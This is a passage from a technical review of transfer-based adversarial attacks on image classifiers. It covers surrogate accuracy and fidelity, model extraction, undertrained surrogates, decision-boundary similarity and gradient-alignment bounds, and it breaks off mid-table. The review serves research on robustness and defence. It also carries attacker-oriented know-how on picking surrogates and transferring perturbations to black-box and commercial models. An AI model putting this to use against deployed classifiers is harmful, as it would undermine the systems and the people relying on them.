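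Real images are less tidy, but a test set of 10,000 photographs still covers very little of a space with 150,000 dimensions. Inspecting the models does not settle the matter either. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) prove that deciding whether two networks agree on every possible input is NP-hard even with both sets of weights, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

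They also measured how much agreement drops on inputs that differ from ordinary images. They labelled a training set from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey images of clothing, with a target model's answers and trained ten copies on it, changing only the random elements of training. The copies agreed with one another on 93.4% of test images, but on only 67.1% of adversarial examples made on the target model and 60.2% of images of random noise. Fixing the initial weights and the order of the training data raised agreement on the adversarial examples only to 73.6%. These figures measure agreement between copies rather than transfer, but they show that models with the same training data and nearly the same answers on ordinary images can respond quite differently to a perturbed one.

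### Accurate copies and faithful copies

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish between accuracy and fidelity as aims for someone copying a model through queries. An accurate copy gives the right answers, whereas a faithful copy gives the target model's answers, including the wrong ones. If the target mistakes a certain cat for a fox, an accurate copy should return "cat" and a faithful one "fox". *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) keeps the same distinction. Jagielski and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants adversarial examples to transfer should aim for fidelity.

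On ordinary images, measuring a copy's fidelity, or how often it agrees with the target model, adds little to measuring its accuracy. Across the copies that Jagielski and colleagues trained on ImageNet, house numbers and small colour photographs, fidelity was higher than accuracy by less than two percentage points. An accurate target model gets most images right, so a copy that agrees with it is mostly giving the right answer too. They point out that an attacker preparing adversarial examples would care about fidelity on perturbed images. That is a better definition, but measuring it requires many more queries of an unusual kind.

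One method recovers the weights of a two-layer network directly, by finding the inputs at which individual units switch on or off. Transfer was tested only for almost exact copies, which agreed with the target model on at least 99.3% of test images. Every adversarial example made on the copies transferred, as expected, because a copy with nearly the same weights also has nearly the same gradients. This result does not show that raising agreement from, say, 85% to 93% by ordinary training would help. The method also needs the target model's raw scores to high precision and took up to about 4.8 million queries, so its results do not show what an attacker on a commercial image service could do.

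### Surrogates that differ in accuracy

An early comparison in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* suggested that a surrogate's accuracy was fairly unimportant to transfer. The researchers trained two surrogates on the outputs of a commercial classifier of handwritten digits, which was 95.0% accurate. One surrogate started from images in a standard collection and reached 81.2% accuracy. The other started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad and reached 67.0%. The commercial classifier misclassified 84.2% of the adversarial examples made with the first surrogate and 78.7% of those made with the second, so doubling the accuracy gap from 14 to 28 percentage points reduced transfer by less than six points. However, the perturbation budget was 0.3 of the pixel range, nearly five times what is usual now, and at a budget of 0.2 the less accurate surrogate's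 examples transferred better.

On traffic signs, a surrogate with 60.1% accuracy transferred at least as well as two with 71.4%. The researchers took this as evidence that accuracy and transfer are not strongly correlated, but three surrogates are too few to show that, and a larger comparison in the same paper suggests otherwise. In that comparison, nine surrogates with different architectures attacked one digit classifier. Their accuracies ranged from 69.0% to 82.8%, and the classifier misclassified between 43.5% and 75.7% of their adversarial examples. The correlation between accuracy and misclassification rate is about 0.88, or about 0.81 without the surrogate that shared the target's architecture and had the highest value on both measures. Accuracy may not be the cause, though. Removing all the convolutional layers reduced transfer the most, and it may also have lowered accuracy.

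A smaller test in the paper holds the architecture fixed. The attacker expands the training set by moving each image a short step in a direction that changes the surrogate's output, then labeling the result with the target model. Tripling the step length changed the surrogate's accuracy by no more than 3%, but at a perturbation budget of 0.25 it cut the target's misclassification rate on adversarial examples from 22.4% to 10.8%. At a budget of 0.5, the rate fell only from 85.2% to 82.1%. Surrogates with the same architecture and source of labels, and nearly the same accuracy, can therefore differ by a factor of two in transfer, at least when the budget is small enough for the direction of the perturbation to matter.

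These results are easier to reconcile if accuracy matters mainly when it is low. Reading digits is easy enough that Amazon's logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, reached 92%. The nine surrogates reached only 69% to 83%, so they had not learned the task well, and whatever made them better at it could also have improved transfer. The near-zero correlations that Zhang and colleagues later found would fit this explanation if their surrogates had all learned their task well.

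### Transfer can peak before training ends

In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) trained five convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and saved each network after every epoch (one pass through the training data). They used the saved networks as surrogates to attack separately trained models of the same five architectures. The surrogates had their lowest validation loss (the loss on images held out from training) between epochs 80 and 89, but by then they transferred less well than they had earlier. In a test between two ResNet-18s, the surrogate transferred best from about epoch 20 to epoch 40.

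With the basic iterative attack, a fully trained ResNet-18 reduced a GoogLeNet's accuracy to 35.4%, whereas an undertrained one reduced it to 5.6%. The fully trained surrogate's attacks transferred far less well even though its own accuracy, 94.3%, was close to the target's 94.9%. An undertrained surrogate with a different architecture from the target's could also do better than a fully trained one with the same architecture. Miller and Vosoughi picked the best epoch after seeing the results, which favours the undertrained surrogates somewhat. But the best epoch was about the same for every target model under all but one attack, so an attacker could find it by testing on other models.

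Undertraining the surrogate helped less, and less consistently, on ImageNet. Attacks from a DenseNet-121 left a ResNet-18 with 5.3% accuracy when the surrogate was undertrained and 17.1% when it was fully trained, but the fully trained surrogate did slightly better when attacks were transferred from a MobileNetV2 to a DenseNet-121. The benefit disappeared between models trained to resist iterative attacks, and it was weaker with Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight. When the learning rate rose and fell in cycles, transfer did too. This suggests that how the surrogate is trained matters more than the number of epochs, an idea developed in later work on early stopping and flat regions of the loss.

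Miller and Vosoughi's results do not show that lower accuracy helps transfer. They define an undertrained model by its higher validation loss and do not tabulate its accuracy. Loss can rise without accuracy falling, because a model can become overconfident in its mistakes without making more of them. Their regression predicts the target model's accuracy after the attack from gradient alignment, the square of gradient alignment, the curvature of the surrogate's loss, and a constant for each surrogate architecture, with an $R^2$ of 0.68. Ordinary accuracy is not among the predictors, so we can't tell whether it would have improved the prediction. The data also come from successive epochs of a few training runs, which are far from independent, and Miller and Vosoughi fitted and evaluated the formula on the same models.

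The same experiment shows that accuracy does matter early in training. Transfer was poor in the first epochs, before the surrogate had learned much, and improved sharply around epoch 30, together with gradient alignment. A network with random weights has input gradients that are unrelated to the classes, so an attack on it does little more than add noise. A surrogate has to learn enough of the task for its gradients to be useful for an attack, but the last few points of accuracy may not improve transfer and may even reduce it.

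These experiments all date from 2016 to 2020 and used convolutional or simpler networks, mostly on small images, so the same turning point may not exist in vision transformers.

### Models with no labels in common

If two models have different labels, the difference between their error rates is not a meaningful accuracy gap, because the rates come from different tasks. A surrogate without the label "snake", for example, cannot classify a snake correctly. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues showed in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* that targeted attacks can still work between such models. They grouped ImageNet classes into 30 broad ones and gave 15 to the surrogates and the other 15 to the target models. They attacked six target architectures, using two surrogates jointly, ten steps and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

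The attacker first sends ordinary images of the surrogates' classes to the target model and records its predictions. If the target model labels most lizards "snake", then "lizard" can stand in for "snake". The attacker then alters an image to move the surrogates' predictions towards "lizard", hoping that the target model will return "snake". This worked for 56.5% of images on average. The best pair, which used spaniels to stand in for the target model's dog classes, reached 69.2%, although either of two dog labels counted as a success. Inkawhich and colleagues put some of the highest targeted success rates between ImageNet models with the same labels at about 50%.

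The attack algorithm also mattered a great deal. The figures above come from an attack that makes the surrogates' internal features resemble those of the stand-in class. An attack on the surrogates' final outputs, using the same stand-ins, reached only 12.3% for snakes and 13.8% for dogs. In a harder split, where the two halves of the classes had less in common, the best pair reached 44.8%.

The table of answers measures agreement on ordinary inputs between models with different sets of labels, and an attacker can compute it beforehand with a modest number of queries. However, it was a rough guide to transfer at best. Inkawhich and colleagues chose 11 pairs of classes in the first split for their strong correspondence, and four of them had average success rates below 25%. When boats stood in for large vehicles, the target models gave a wrong answer 59.9% of the time but the attacker's chosen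 answer only 2.1% of the time. They suspect that strong correspondence is necessary for reliable success, but they did not test weakly matched pairs. The starting image also made a large difference. With "lizard" standing in for "snake", the attack succeeded on 84% of monkey images and 32% of clothing images, using the same models.

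## Can similarity of decision boundaries be defined and measured?

A classifier's answer changes only when its input crosses a decision boundary. If the surrogate's and target's boundaries lie close together around an image, a change that moves the image across one will usually move it across the other, so the adversarial example transfers. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) trace this explanation to 2016 work by Papernot and colleagues.

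Agreement on ordinary images does not guarantee such closeness. The previous section's attack on the linear classifier $a$ switches $a$ to "dog" at a perturbation budget of 0.09, but switches $b$ only at a budget of 1, eleven times as large.

Real models may have closer boundaries than that. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) argue in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* that accurate models must have similar boundaries because they all approximate the true one. In their tests on CIFAR-10, attacks built on a DenseNet with 94.2% accuracy fooled a ResNet on 72.0% of images, while attacks built on LeNet, an older network with 76.9% accuracy, fooled it on 29.0%. These results fit their explanation, but they would also fit several others. Testing the explanation properly requires a way to measure the distance between two boundaries.

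### Walking until the answer changes

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, start at an input $x$, choose a direction $d$ of length 1, and move along it until the model $f$ changes its answer. The length of that walk is the minimum distance. They repeat the walk with a second model in the same direction and call the difference between the two lengths the inter-boundary distance:

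$$m_f(x,d) = \min\{\epsilon > 0 : f(x+\epsilon d) \neq f(x)\}, \qquad \Delta_d(f_1,f_2,x) = \big|m_{f_1}(x,d) - m_{f_2}(x,d)\big|$$

Nobody can check every direction, so they use three kinds.

- The legitimate direction points to the nearest test input from a different class.
- The adversarial direction points to an adversarial example made on the first model.
- The random direction points to a random input that the first model puts in a different class from $x$.

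They compared a logistic regression, a support vector machine (SVM) and a neural network on recognizing handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset and on sorting Android apps from the DREBIN dataset into malware and harmless software. They measured straight-line (Euclidean) distance and averaged it over the test set.

For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than the input was to either. In the legitimate direction, the logistic regression's boundary was about 4 away from a typical digit, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 of that boundary. Boundaries were nearest to the input in adversarial directions and farthest in random ones. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern on DREBIN, and also when they measured distance as the sum of the absolute changes instead of the straight-line distance.

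The main exception was the SVM, which gave much larger inter-boundary distances in the adversarial direction when used as the surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues suspect the cause was their implementation, which trained a separate classifier for each digit and so led to a different kind of attack.

For two neural networks, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 from the input in the adversarial direction, and the inter-boundary distance was 0.32. When the target model was adversarially trained, the inter-boundary distance rose to 0.63. The smallest step that fools both models is never longer than the distance to the surrogate's boundary plus the inter-boundary distance, which averages 2.27 for the adversarially trained target. The attack used a step of 5, so it usually overshot both boundaries.

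A step of 5 is large, though. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit, it changes each by 18% of the full range. A mean of 2.27 could also leave the target model's boundary beyond 5 for up to 45% of inputs. The real spread is probably much narrower, since the transfer rate at that step size was about 95% in a related test between two undefended networks. Tramèr and colleagues did not check whether pairs of models with closer boundaries had higher transfer rates, which an attacker choosing a surrogate would want to know.

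### Closeness in many directions, and where it fails

Two boundaries could be close in one adversarial direction and far apart in all the others. To check for this, Tramèr and colleagues looked for as many perpendicular attack directions as possible from the same input. At most $1/\alpha^2$ perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with the gradient. If a cosine of 0.15 is enough to fool the model, there can be up to 44 such directions.

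On average, 44 directions fooled a fully connected network on MNIST, and 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper one. Random mixtures of the 44 directions fooled the second network 89% of the time. Between two convolutional networks, only about 2 of 15 directions transferred, although random mixtures still worked 63% of the time. The region of shared errors was therefore much narrower for convolutional networks, the kind most later studies use.

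The boundaries are close partly because of the data. Tramèr and colleagues shifted images of 3s towards the average 7, and 7s towards the average 3, without using any model. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic one, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. Any model that separates the two digits mainly along the line between their averages will have a boundary somewhere on that line.

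They also built a case in which this does not hold. They gave two central pixels of each image opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. A quadratic model can multiply the two values and use the sign of the product to tell the digits apart, but a linear model cannot. Both models remained accurate and easy to fool, but adversarial examples made for one did not fool the other, whereas more than 60% had transferred on the unmodified digits. Two models can thus be accurate and vulnerable, and take the same pixels as input, yet have different decision boundaries.

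### Maps of the boundary

Liu and colleagues extended the comparison to ImageNet. They altered one photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction perpendicular to it, and outlined the region in which each of five networks still classified the image as "anemone fish". The outlines aligned well, even though the gradients of different networks were nearly perpendicular to each other. VGG-16's region also had a small hole near the photograph that the other networks' regions lacked, so an attack that stops inside the hole fools only VGG-16.

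A single photograph and a single plane give little evidence about five networks. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) turns maps of decision regions into a similarity score for two models. Each plane passes through three random CIFAR-10 images, and both models label 2,500 points on it. The score is the share of points that get the same label from both models, averaged over 500 planes.

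Two ResNet-18s that differed only in the random elements of training agreed on 83.7% of points. Two small vision transformers compared in the same way agreed on 75.1%, and two MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention, agreed on 66.5%. Convolutional networks of different designs had similar decision regions, while the transformers and MLP-Mixers differed from them and from each other. Training one network on another's outputs usually made the two networks' regions more alike.

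Like label disagreement on ordinary images, the score does not correct for chance or accuracy. The vision transformers classified only 75.5% of test images correctly, so two of them could disagree more than two ResNets could. Accuracy can't fully explain the differences in agreement, because the MLP-Mixers were more accurate than the transformers but agreed less. A more serious problem for predicting transfer is that the planes run between ordinary images, while an attack changes an image along directions in which ordinary images hardly ever differ.

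Some measures with "boundary" in their name do not locate a boundary. For example, *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) uses "decision boundary variability" to mean label disagreement, the rate at which two training runs disagree on data points.

### One pair of boundaries, two results

Suppose the surrogate and target models each have a flat boundary, and the cosine of the angle between their unit normals (the directions pointing straight at each boundary) is 0.6. An input lies 0.3 from the surrogate's boundary and 0.8 from the target's. The perturbation budget is a straight-line distance of 1.

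The attacker moves the input by 1 along the surrogate's normal. This takes it well past the surrogate's boundary, but only $1 \times 0.6 = 0.6$ towards the target model's, which is 0.8 away, so the attack doesn't transfer. With the roles swapped, the attacker moves the input by 1 along the target model's normal. The input passes the target model's boundary at 0.8 and also moves 0.6 towards the surrogate's, which is 0.3 away, so this attack transfers.

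| Attack made on | Its own boundary, along the step | The other boundary, along the step | Inter-boundary distance | Fools both at budget 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 0.3 | 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33 | 1.03 | No |
| Target model | 0.8 | 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 | 0.3 | Yes |

The angle between the boundaries is the same both ways, so no score based on the angle alone could predict both results. The inter-boundary distance in the adversarial direction differs because it depends on which model's adversarial direction is used. The distance in the legitimate direction would be the same both ways. The results also depend on the budget, since neither attack fools both models below 0.8 and both attacks do from 1.33 upwards.

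### Does asymmetric transfer refute the boundary account?

Wu and colleagues found this kind of asymmetry between real networks. On ImageNet, with a budget of 15 on the 0 to 255 scale, an iterative attack from DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 on 58.7% of images, while the same attack from VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 on 15.9%. With FGSM, the rates were 47.6% and 19.1%. Their text compares 58.7% with 19.1%, which mixes the two attacks. They conclude that similar decision boundaries are not enough to explain transfer, because similarity is symmetric and transfer is not.

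The conclusion is correct but incomplete, because something symmetric could still play a large role in their own results. Adversarial images transferred between VGG-13 and VGG-16 at nearly equal rates, 90.7% in one direction and 91.1% in the other. The asymmetry between other pairs follows a simple pattern, which is easiest to see in odds, the share of images that transfer divided by the share that don't. Suppose the odds are a symmetric similarity multiplied by one number for the surrogate and another for the target model. Dividing the odds from A to B by the odds from B to A then cancels the similarity, so the ratio for A and B times the ratio for B and C should equal the ratio for A and C.

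The odds of fooling VGG-13 from ResNet-18 are 3.8 times the odds in the other direction, and the odds of fooling ResNet-18 from DenseNet-121 are 1.8 times the reverse. If the asymmetry came only from properties of individual models, the ratio between VGG-13 and DenseNet-121 would be the product of these two, 6.9. The measured ratio is 7.5, and every other set of three among the six networks fits to within about a quarter. For this one attack and these six convolutional networks, the asymmetry therefore seems to come from individual models, some of which are easier to fool or make poorer surrogates than others. A symmetric measure of boundary closeness could still account for the part of the odds that is the same in both directions.

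### Targeted attacks depend on more boundaries

The other common objection is that models with similar boundaries should give similar answers, so targeted attacks should transfer between them about as well as untargeted ones. In tests by Liu and colleagues, most untargeted adversarial examples transferred, but ResNet-50 gave the attacker's chosen label to only 2% of the targeted examples made on VGG-16.

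A model with 1,000 labels has a boundary for every pair of labels whose regions touch, but this objection assumes it has only one. If two models agree exactly on which images are cats, but the cat region is surrounded by "dog" in one and by "fox" in the other, every untargeted attack that starts from a cat transfers between them, and no attack aimed at "dog" does. Untargeted attacks depend on the edge of the correct region and targeted attacks on the edge of the chosen wrong region, so anyone measuring boundary similarity has to specify which edge they use.

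The maps by Liu and colleagues fit this reading. As the anemone fish image was moved along VGG-16's gradient, all three ResNets first switched to the same wrong label, "orange". Farther out, even the ResNets gave different labels from one another. No network gave more than 21 different labels across the whole plane, so about 98% of possible target labels could not be reached there. On a second plane, built from a joint attack on four networks, the regions with the attack's target label lined up well for those four. ResNet-101, which the attack had not used, had a much smaller region with that label.

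### The pointwise reply

Katzir and Elovici answer both objections by considering individual adversarial examples instead of overall similarity. Let $x$ be an input that both models classify correctly and $x'$ an adversarial example made from it on the surrogate. They argue that $x'$ transfers if and only if $x$ and $x'$ lie on different sides of one of the target model's boundaries. This explains why transfer can be asymmetric, since swapping the models produces a different $x'$. It also explains the gap between untargeted and targeted success, since $x'$ can leave the region of the correct class without entering that of the attacker's chosen class.

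Katzir and Elovici present this as a proof, and it is valid, but only because the statement is true by definition. A decision boundary is where a model's label changes, so saying that $x$ and $x'$ are on different sides of the target model's boundary means that the model labels them differently, which is also the definition of transfer. The statement would hold even for a target model that gave every image a random label. No experiment could contradict it, so it can't explain why some surrogates do better than others.

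The boundary account also doesn't help an attacker predict transfer beforehand. Once $x'$ is fixed, transfer depends only on where the target model's boundary lies, not on the surrogate. The direct way to find out is to submit $x'$ to the target, which is the attack itself. Katzir and Elovici accept this and equate predicting transfer with knowing the position of that boundary, which they then tested by retraining models from different random starts. The account becomes useful only with a further claim that could be false, such as that the target model's boundary usually lies within some distance of the surrogate's.

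### What it takes to measure a boundary

Any such claim must account for the number of directions in input space. In the 150,000 or so dimensions of an ImageNet photograph, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.0026 with any given direction. If a flat boundary is 1 away along its normal, a straight path towards it in a typical random direction is nearly 400 long. Somepalli and colleagues prove that a network whose output varies smoothly gives nearly the same output over most of the input space. When they scrambled the pixels of their images and redrew the maps, the regions were large and featureless. Two models could agree across almost all of the input space and still differ at every boundary that an attack would reach.

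Adversarial directions are more informative, but there are many of them and the boundary is curved. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied single ResNets on CIFAR-10. They found the shortest path to the boundary, then the shortest path perpendicular to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance grew slowly from one direction to the next, and the boundary usually stayed close in the directions between them. It was also more sharply curved in these directions than in random ones. Two attacks on the same surrogate can therefore follow almost equally short paths to quite different parts of its boundary, and a measurement along one path may not hold for the other.

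Paiton and colleagues also found that the training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than architecture or accuracy did. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and flattened it, and for most classes it evened out the mix of wrong labels nearby. Tramèr and colleagues saw only a small displacement in 2017, perhaps because adversarial training was much weaker then. A surrogate that shares the target model's architecture but not its training could have a very different boundary.

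Sampling adds uncertainty. Somepalli and colleagues labelled 1.25 million points for each pair of models, but points on the same plane are not independent, so the effective sample size is closer to 500, the number of planes. For an average agreement of 80%, the standard error could then be almost two percentage points in the worst case. That would be too large to distinguish the two VGG networks' 80.9% agreement under one training algorithm from their 81.2% under another, but small enough to detect the gap between ResNets and MLP-Mixers. Paiton and colleagues used only 100 images.

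An attacker also needs the target model's predictions. Tramèr and colleagues moved in steps of 0.05, so reaching a boundary at a distance of 2 takes about 40 queries for one image and one direction. Binary search would take fewer queries, but it can miss a place where the prediction changes and then changes back, so Liu and colleagues searched in small, even steps.

The attacker can freely measure only the surrogate's own boundary, and some evidence suggests that doing so doesn't help predict transfer. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compared defended CIFAR-10 surrogates by their accuracy under a strong direct attack, which is roughly the share of images that lie farther from the boundary than the attack budget. The correlation with transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. The comparison used only one surrogate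 from each tenth of the ranking, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

Several recent studies that compare surrogates use other quantities. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) comes closest to the boundary account. It defines a discrepancy between the populations of possible surrogates and possible target models, restricted to a local region relevant to adversarial examples, and uses this discrepancy to bound the gap between an attack's success on the two populations. An attacker would still have to guess what the population of target models looks like. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends testing a model against surrogates with high and low CKA scores. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) selects surrogates by which pixels they are sensitive to, because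 a perturbation that relies on pixels the target model smooths or ignores will lose most of its effect.

### Measuring in the attack's own direction

The obvious choice of direction is the one the attack will take, and Wu and colleagues give a good argument for it. They smoothed out local fluctuations in the surrogate's gradient by averaging it over noisy copies of the image. When they mapped the models' predictions around one image, a small step along either the averaged gradient or the part that averaging removed fooled the surrogate, a ResNet-34. A small step along the averaged gradient also fooled the target, a DenseNet-121, but even a large step along the removed part did not change its prediction.

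The same change raised the transfer rate from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 from 24.1% to 49.2%, with the same number of gradient computations. Neither model's decision boundary changed, so a similarity score that doesn't account for the attack could not have predicted the gain.

Measuring along the attack's direction avoids this problem, but what it measures is transfer. Let $d_s(x)$ be the direction of a one-step attack on the surrogate, and $m_t$ the minimum distance for the target model $t$. If the surrogate gives way first and neither model switches back farther along the line, then

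$$\text{transfer rate at budget } \varepsilon = \text{share of inputs with } m_t\big(x, d_s(x)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

Liu and colleagues plotted a curve close to this one for attacks from VGG-16 on ResNet-152, using the smallest step along VGG-16's gradient that fools both models. To fool both on all 100 images, they needed a root mean square change of about 81 on the 0 to 255 scale, more than three times the average change in their main experiments.

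The curve is more informative than a single transfer rate because it covers every budget and distinguishes examples that nearly transfer from those that are far from transferring. But a different attack on the same surrogate would give a different curve, so the curve is not a general measure of similarity between two models. Even within one iterative attack, the direction can change with the budget. Distances along one attack that takes little compute might still predict the success of other attacks, but this would have to be tested on held-out attacks and target models.

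## Do aligned gradients predict transfer?

Finding a model's boundary along an attack's path takes many queries and is almost the same as carrying out the attack. Comparing gradients could be quicker. The surrogate's input gradient gives the attack's initial direction, and the target model's gradient predicts the effect of a step in that direction before anyone alters the image. The prediction is accurate if the step is small enough, but most attacks go further than that.

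### What a small step does to the target model

Let $\hat g$ and $g$ be the input gradients of the surrogate's loss and the target model's loss at the same image. The attacker moves the image a straight-line distance $e$ along $\hat g$. Over a short distance the target model's loss $L_t$ is nearly linear, so

$$\Delta L_t \approx e\,\frac{\hat g}{\|\hat g\|}\cdot g = e\,\|g\|\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients and $\cos\varphi$ is their gradient alignment. If $e$ is 0.5 and the cosine is 0.5, the loss rises by 0.5 for a target model with a gradient norm of 2, but by only 0.1 for one with a norm of 0.4.

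An attacker with direct access to the target model would follow $g$ and raise the loss by $e\|g\|$, which is 1 for the more sensitive model and 0.2 for the less sensitive one. The transfer attack achieves half of that in both cases, so gradient alignment is the fraction of a direct attack's gain that the transfer attack keeps. Swapping the surrogate and target does not change the alignment, but it can change the gradient norm, which depends only on the target. Transfer can therefore be easier in one direction than the other.

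For FGSM, which moves every pixel value by the same amount $\varepsilon$, the fraction is slightly different:

$$\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(\hat g_i)\, g_i}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

In a maximum-norm attack, each pixel value is weighted by how strongly the target model's loss depends on it. Its weight is added if the two gradients have the same sign there and subtracted if they don't. If the signs agree on 57% of the total weight, the attack keeps 14% of the direct attack's gain (57% minus 43%). Swapping the two models can change this fraction, because the weights come from the target model. Most studies of these attacks nevertheless report the ordinary cosine.

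A rise in loss also may not cause an error. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a rise of 0.5 multiplies the probability of the right label by about 0.61. A target model that starts at 0.9 drops to 0.55 and still gives the right answer, but one that starts at 0.7 drops to 0.42 and may not. The formula doesn't include how far the model is from changing its answer, and it doesn't predict which wrong label the model would give.

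### Tests on digits and Android apps

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this result and tested it on classifiers with two classes. Besides the size of the target model's gradient and the gradient alignment, they measured how much the surrogate's loss varies with its training data:

$$V(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[L(\hat\theta_D, x, y)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_D\big[L(\hat\theta_D, x, y)\big]^2$$

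Here $\hat\theta_D$ denotes the surrogate's parameters after training on a data set $D$, and the averages are over data sets drawn from the same source. An attacker maximizes the loss of one particular surrogate. If training on a different sample would have moved the maxima of that loss, the maximum the attacker finds depends partly on the sample, and a target model trained on other data is less likely to share it.

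In one experiment, classifiers distinguished handwritten 8s from 9s. The target models and the surrogates learned from separate sets of 5,900 images, and the attacker sent no queries. The classifiers were support vector machines, logistic regressions, ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests, each in a more complex and a simpler version. For most of them, the simpler version had stronger regularization, a heavier penalty on complexity during training.

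The simpler target models had smaller gradients and were harder to fool by direct attack. The simpler surrogates had less variable losses and transferred better on average. For every kind of surrogate, the difference between the versions had a p-value below 0.01. In the binomial test that Demontis and colleagues used, a value that low means the same version transferred better in all ten repetitions. In a second experiment, on Android malware, two of the five comparisons had p-values of 0.02, meaning one version transferred better in nine of the ten. The repetitions on digits drew on the same pool of images, so they were not fully independent, but the direction of the effect is clear. The effect also held on digits when the surrogates had only a fifth of the training data.

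Gradient alignment correlated significantly with the similarity between the perturbations computed on the surrogate and on the target model, which is unsurprising because the attack computes both from the gradients. It also correlated significantly with the target model's error under the transfer attack divided by its error under a direct attack. This second correlation is more informative. The first-order formula predicts it because dividing by the direct attack's success should roughly cancel the target model's own sensitivity. Demontis and colleagues tested this correlation on digits at a perturbation budget of 1, the smallest of their three, where the linear approximation should work best.

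They warn against comparing gradient size or loss variability across different kinds of model. Their more complex logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the easiest model to fool. Alignment can be compared across kinds of model, so it is more useful to someone choosing between, say, a neural network and a support vector machine. However, the experiments used small classifiers with two classes, so they did not test whether alignment predicts which of many wrong labels the target model will give.

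### A guarantee that is too weak to use

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, proved a lower bound on the probability of transfer that depends on gradient alignment and smoothness. A model is smooth if its input gradient changes slowly as the input moves. Zhang and colleagues, the group that retested the commercial services, restate the bound in a form that comes down to

$$\Pr[\text{transfer}] \;\ge\; C - k\sqrt{1-\underline{S}}$$

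where $\underline{S}$ is the lowest gradient alignment on any input. The constant $C$ is larger if both models are accurate, the attack usually fools the surrogate, and the surrogate is smooth. The bound assumes a limit on each model's curvature and on the length of the perturbation. An example counts as transferred only if both models classify the original image correctly and the altered one wrongly.

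The bound provides very little information about real models. Zhang and colleagues argue that the correction for the target model is small. If it is, and the attack nearly always fools the surrogate, $k$ is close to $\sqrt 2$. They measured an average alignment of 0.141 between an ordinary ResNet-18 and an ordinary VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Even if the lowest alignment were that high, the term after the minus sign would be about 1.31. $C$ can't usefully exceed 1, since the bound would then give a probability above 1 for perfectly aligned models. The lower bound on the probability of transfer is therefore negative, so it guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing any transfer would require an alignment above 0.5 on every input, and guaranteeing a rate of one half would require at least 0.875. In practice, the VGG-16 misclassified 42.3% of the ResNet-18's adversarial examples at a budget of 4/255 and 90.6%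 at 16/255.

The bound is loose because it has to cover every perturbation that fools the surrogate, including those least favourable to transfer. Two gradients with a cosine of 0.141 are about 82 degrees apart, so a perturbation can lie within 90 degrees of one and still point away from the other. Actual attacks follow the surrogate's gradient much more closely, at least at the start.

The restated version also has a gap. Zhang and colleagues measure curvature only at ordinary images, which makes it computable. But the error of a linear approximation depends on the curvature along the whole path from the original image to the altered one, and the curvature could be higher along that path. The theorem is better read as a list of factors that plausibly influence transfer than as a way to predict it.

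### Why slightly robust surrogates transfer well

Zhang and colleagues used these influences to explain why adversarial training with a small perturbation budget produces better surrogates than ordinary training, but the advantage shrinks and then disappears as the budget grows. Neither accuracy nor a general rule that robust surrogates are better would explain this rise and fall.

They define smoothness by the largest eigenvalue $\sigma$ of the loss's matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input, averaged over images. It measures how sharply the loss bends in the direction where it bends most, so a smaller value means a smoother model. If the loss is at a minimum at image $x$, then for perturbations of length up to $\rho$

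$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\big[L(x+\delta)-L(x)\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\rho^2$$

Adversarial training minimizes the loss at the worst perturbed image, and so penalizes curvature in proportion to the square of the training budget.

In their measurements, small training budgets made the surrogates much smoother and only slightly reduced their alignment with ordinary target models. Beyond a certain point, larger budgets added little smoothness but kept reducing alignment. The best training budget depended on the data set and the attack's budget.

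Zhang and colleagues suggest that alignment falls because adversarial training changes the distribution of the training data. Adversarial examples differ statistically from ordinary images, and a larger perturbation budget lets them differ more. To test the idea, they changed the data in four other ways. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one image into another and blends their labels, Cutout masks part of an image, and label smoothing moves some of the label's probability to other classes. On CIFAR-10, all four reduced alignment with ordinary target models. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Cutout made little difference. The methods that changed the labels reduced alignment the most. These results fit the hypothesis but don't show that the same mechanism operates in adversarial training.

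### Smoothness and alignment can move separately

Zhang and colleagues added penalties during training to make surrogates smoother without changing the data. Some penalized the gradient of the loss or of the outputs with respect to the input. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) instead seeks weights in a flat region of the training loss. The table gives the alignment of several ResNet-18 surrogates with an ordinary VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, and the success rate of their untargeted attacks on it.

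| Surrogate's training | Gradient alignment | Success at 4/255 | Success at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
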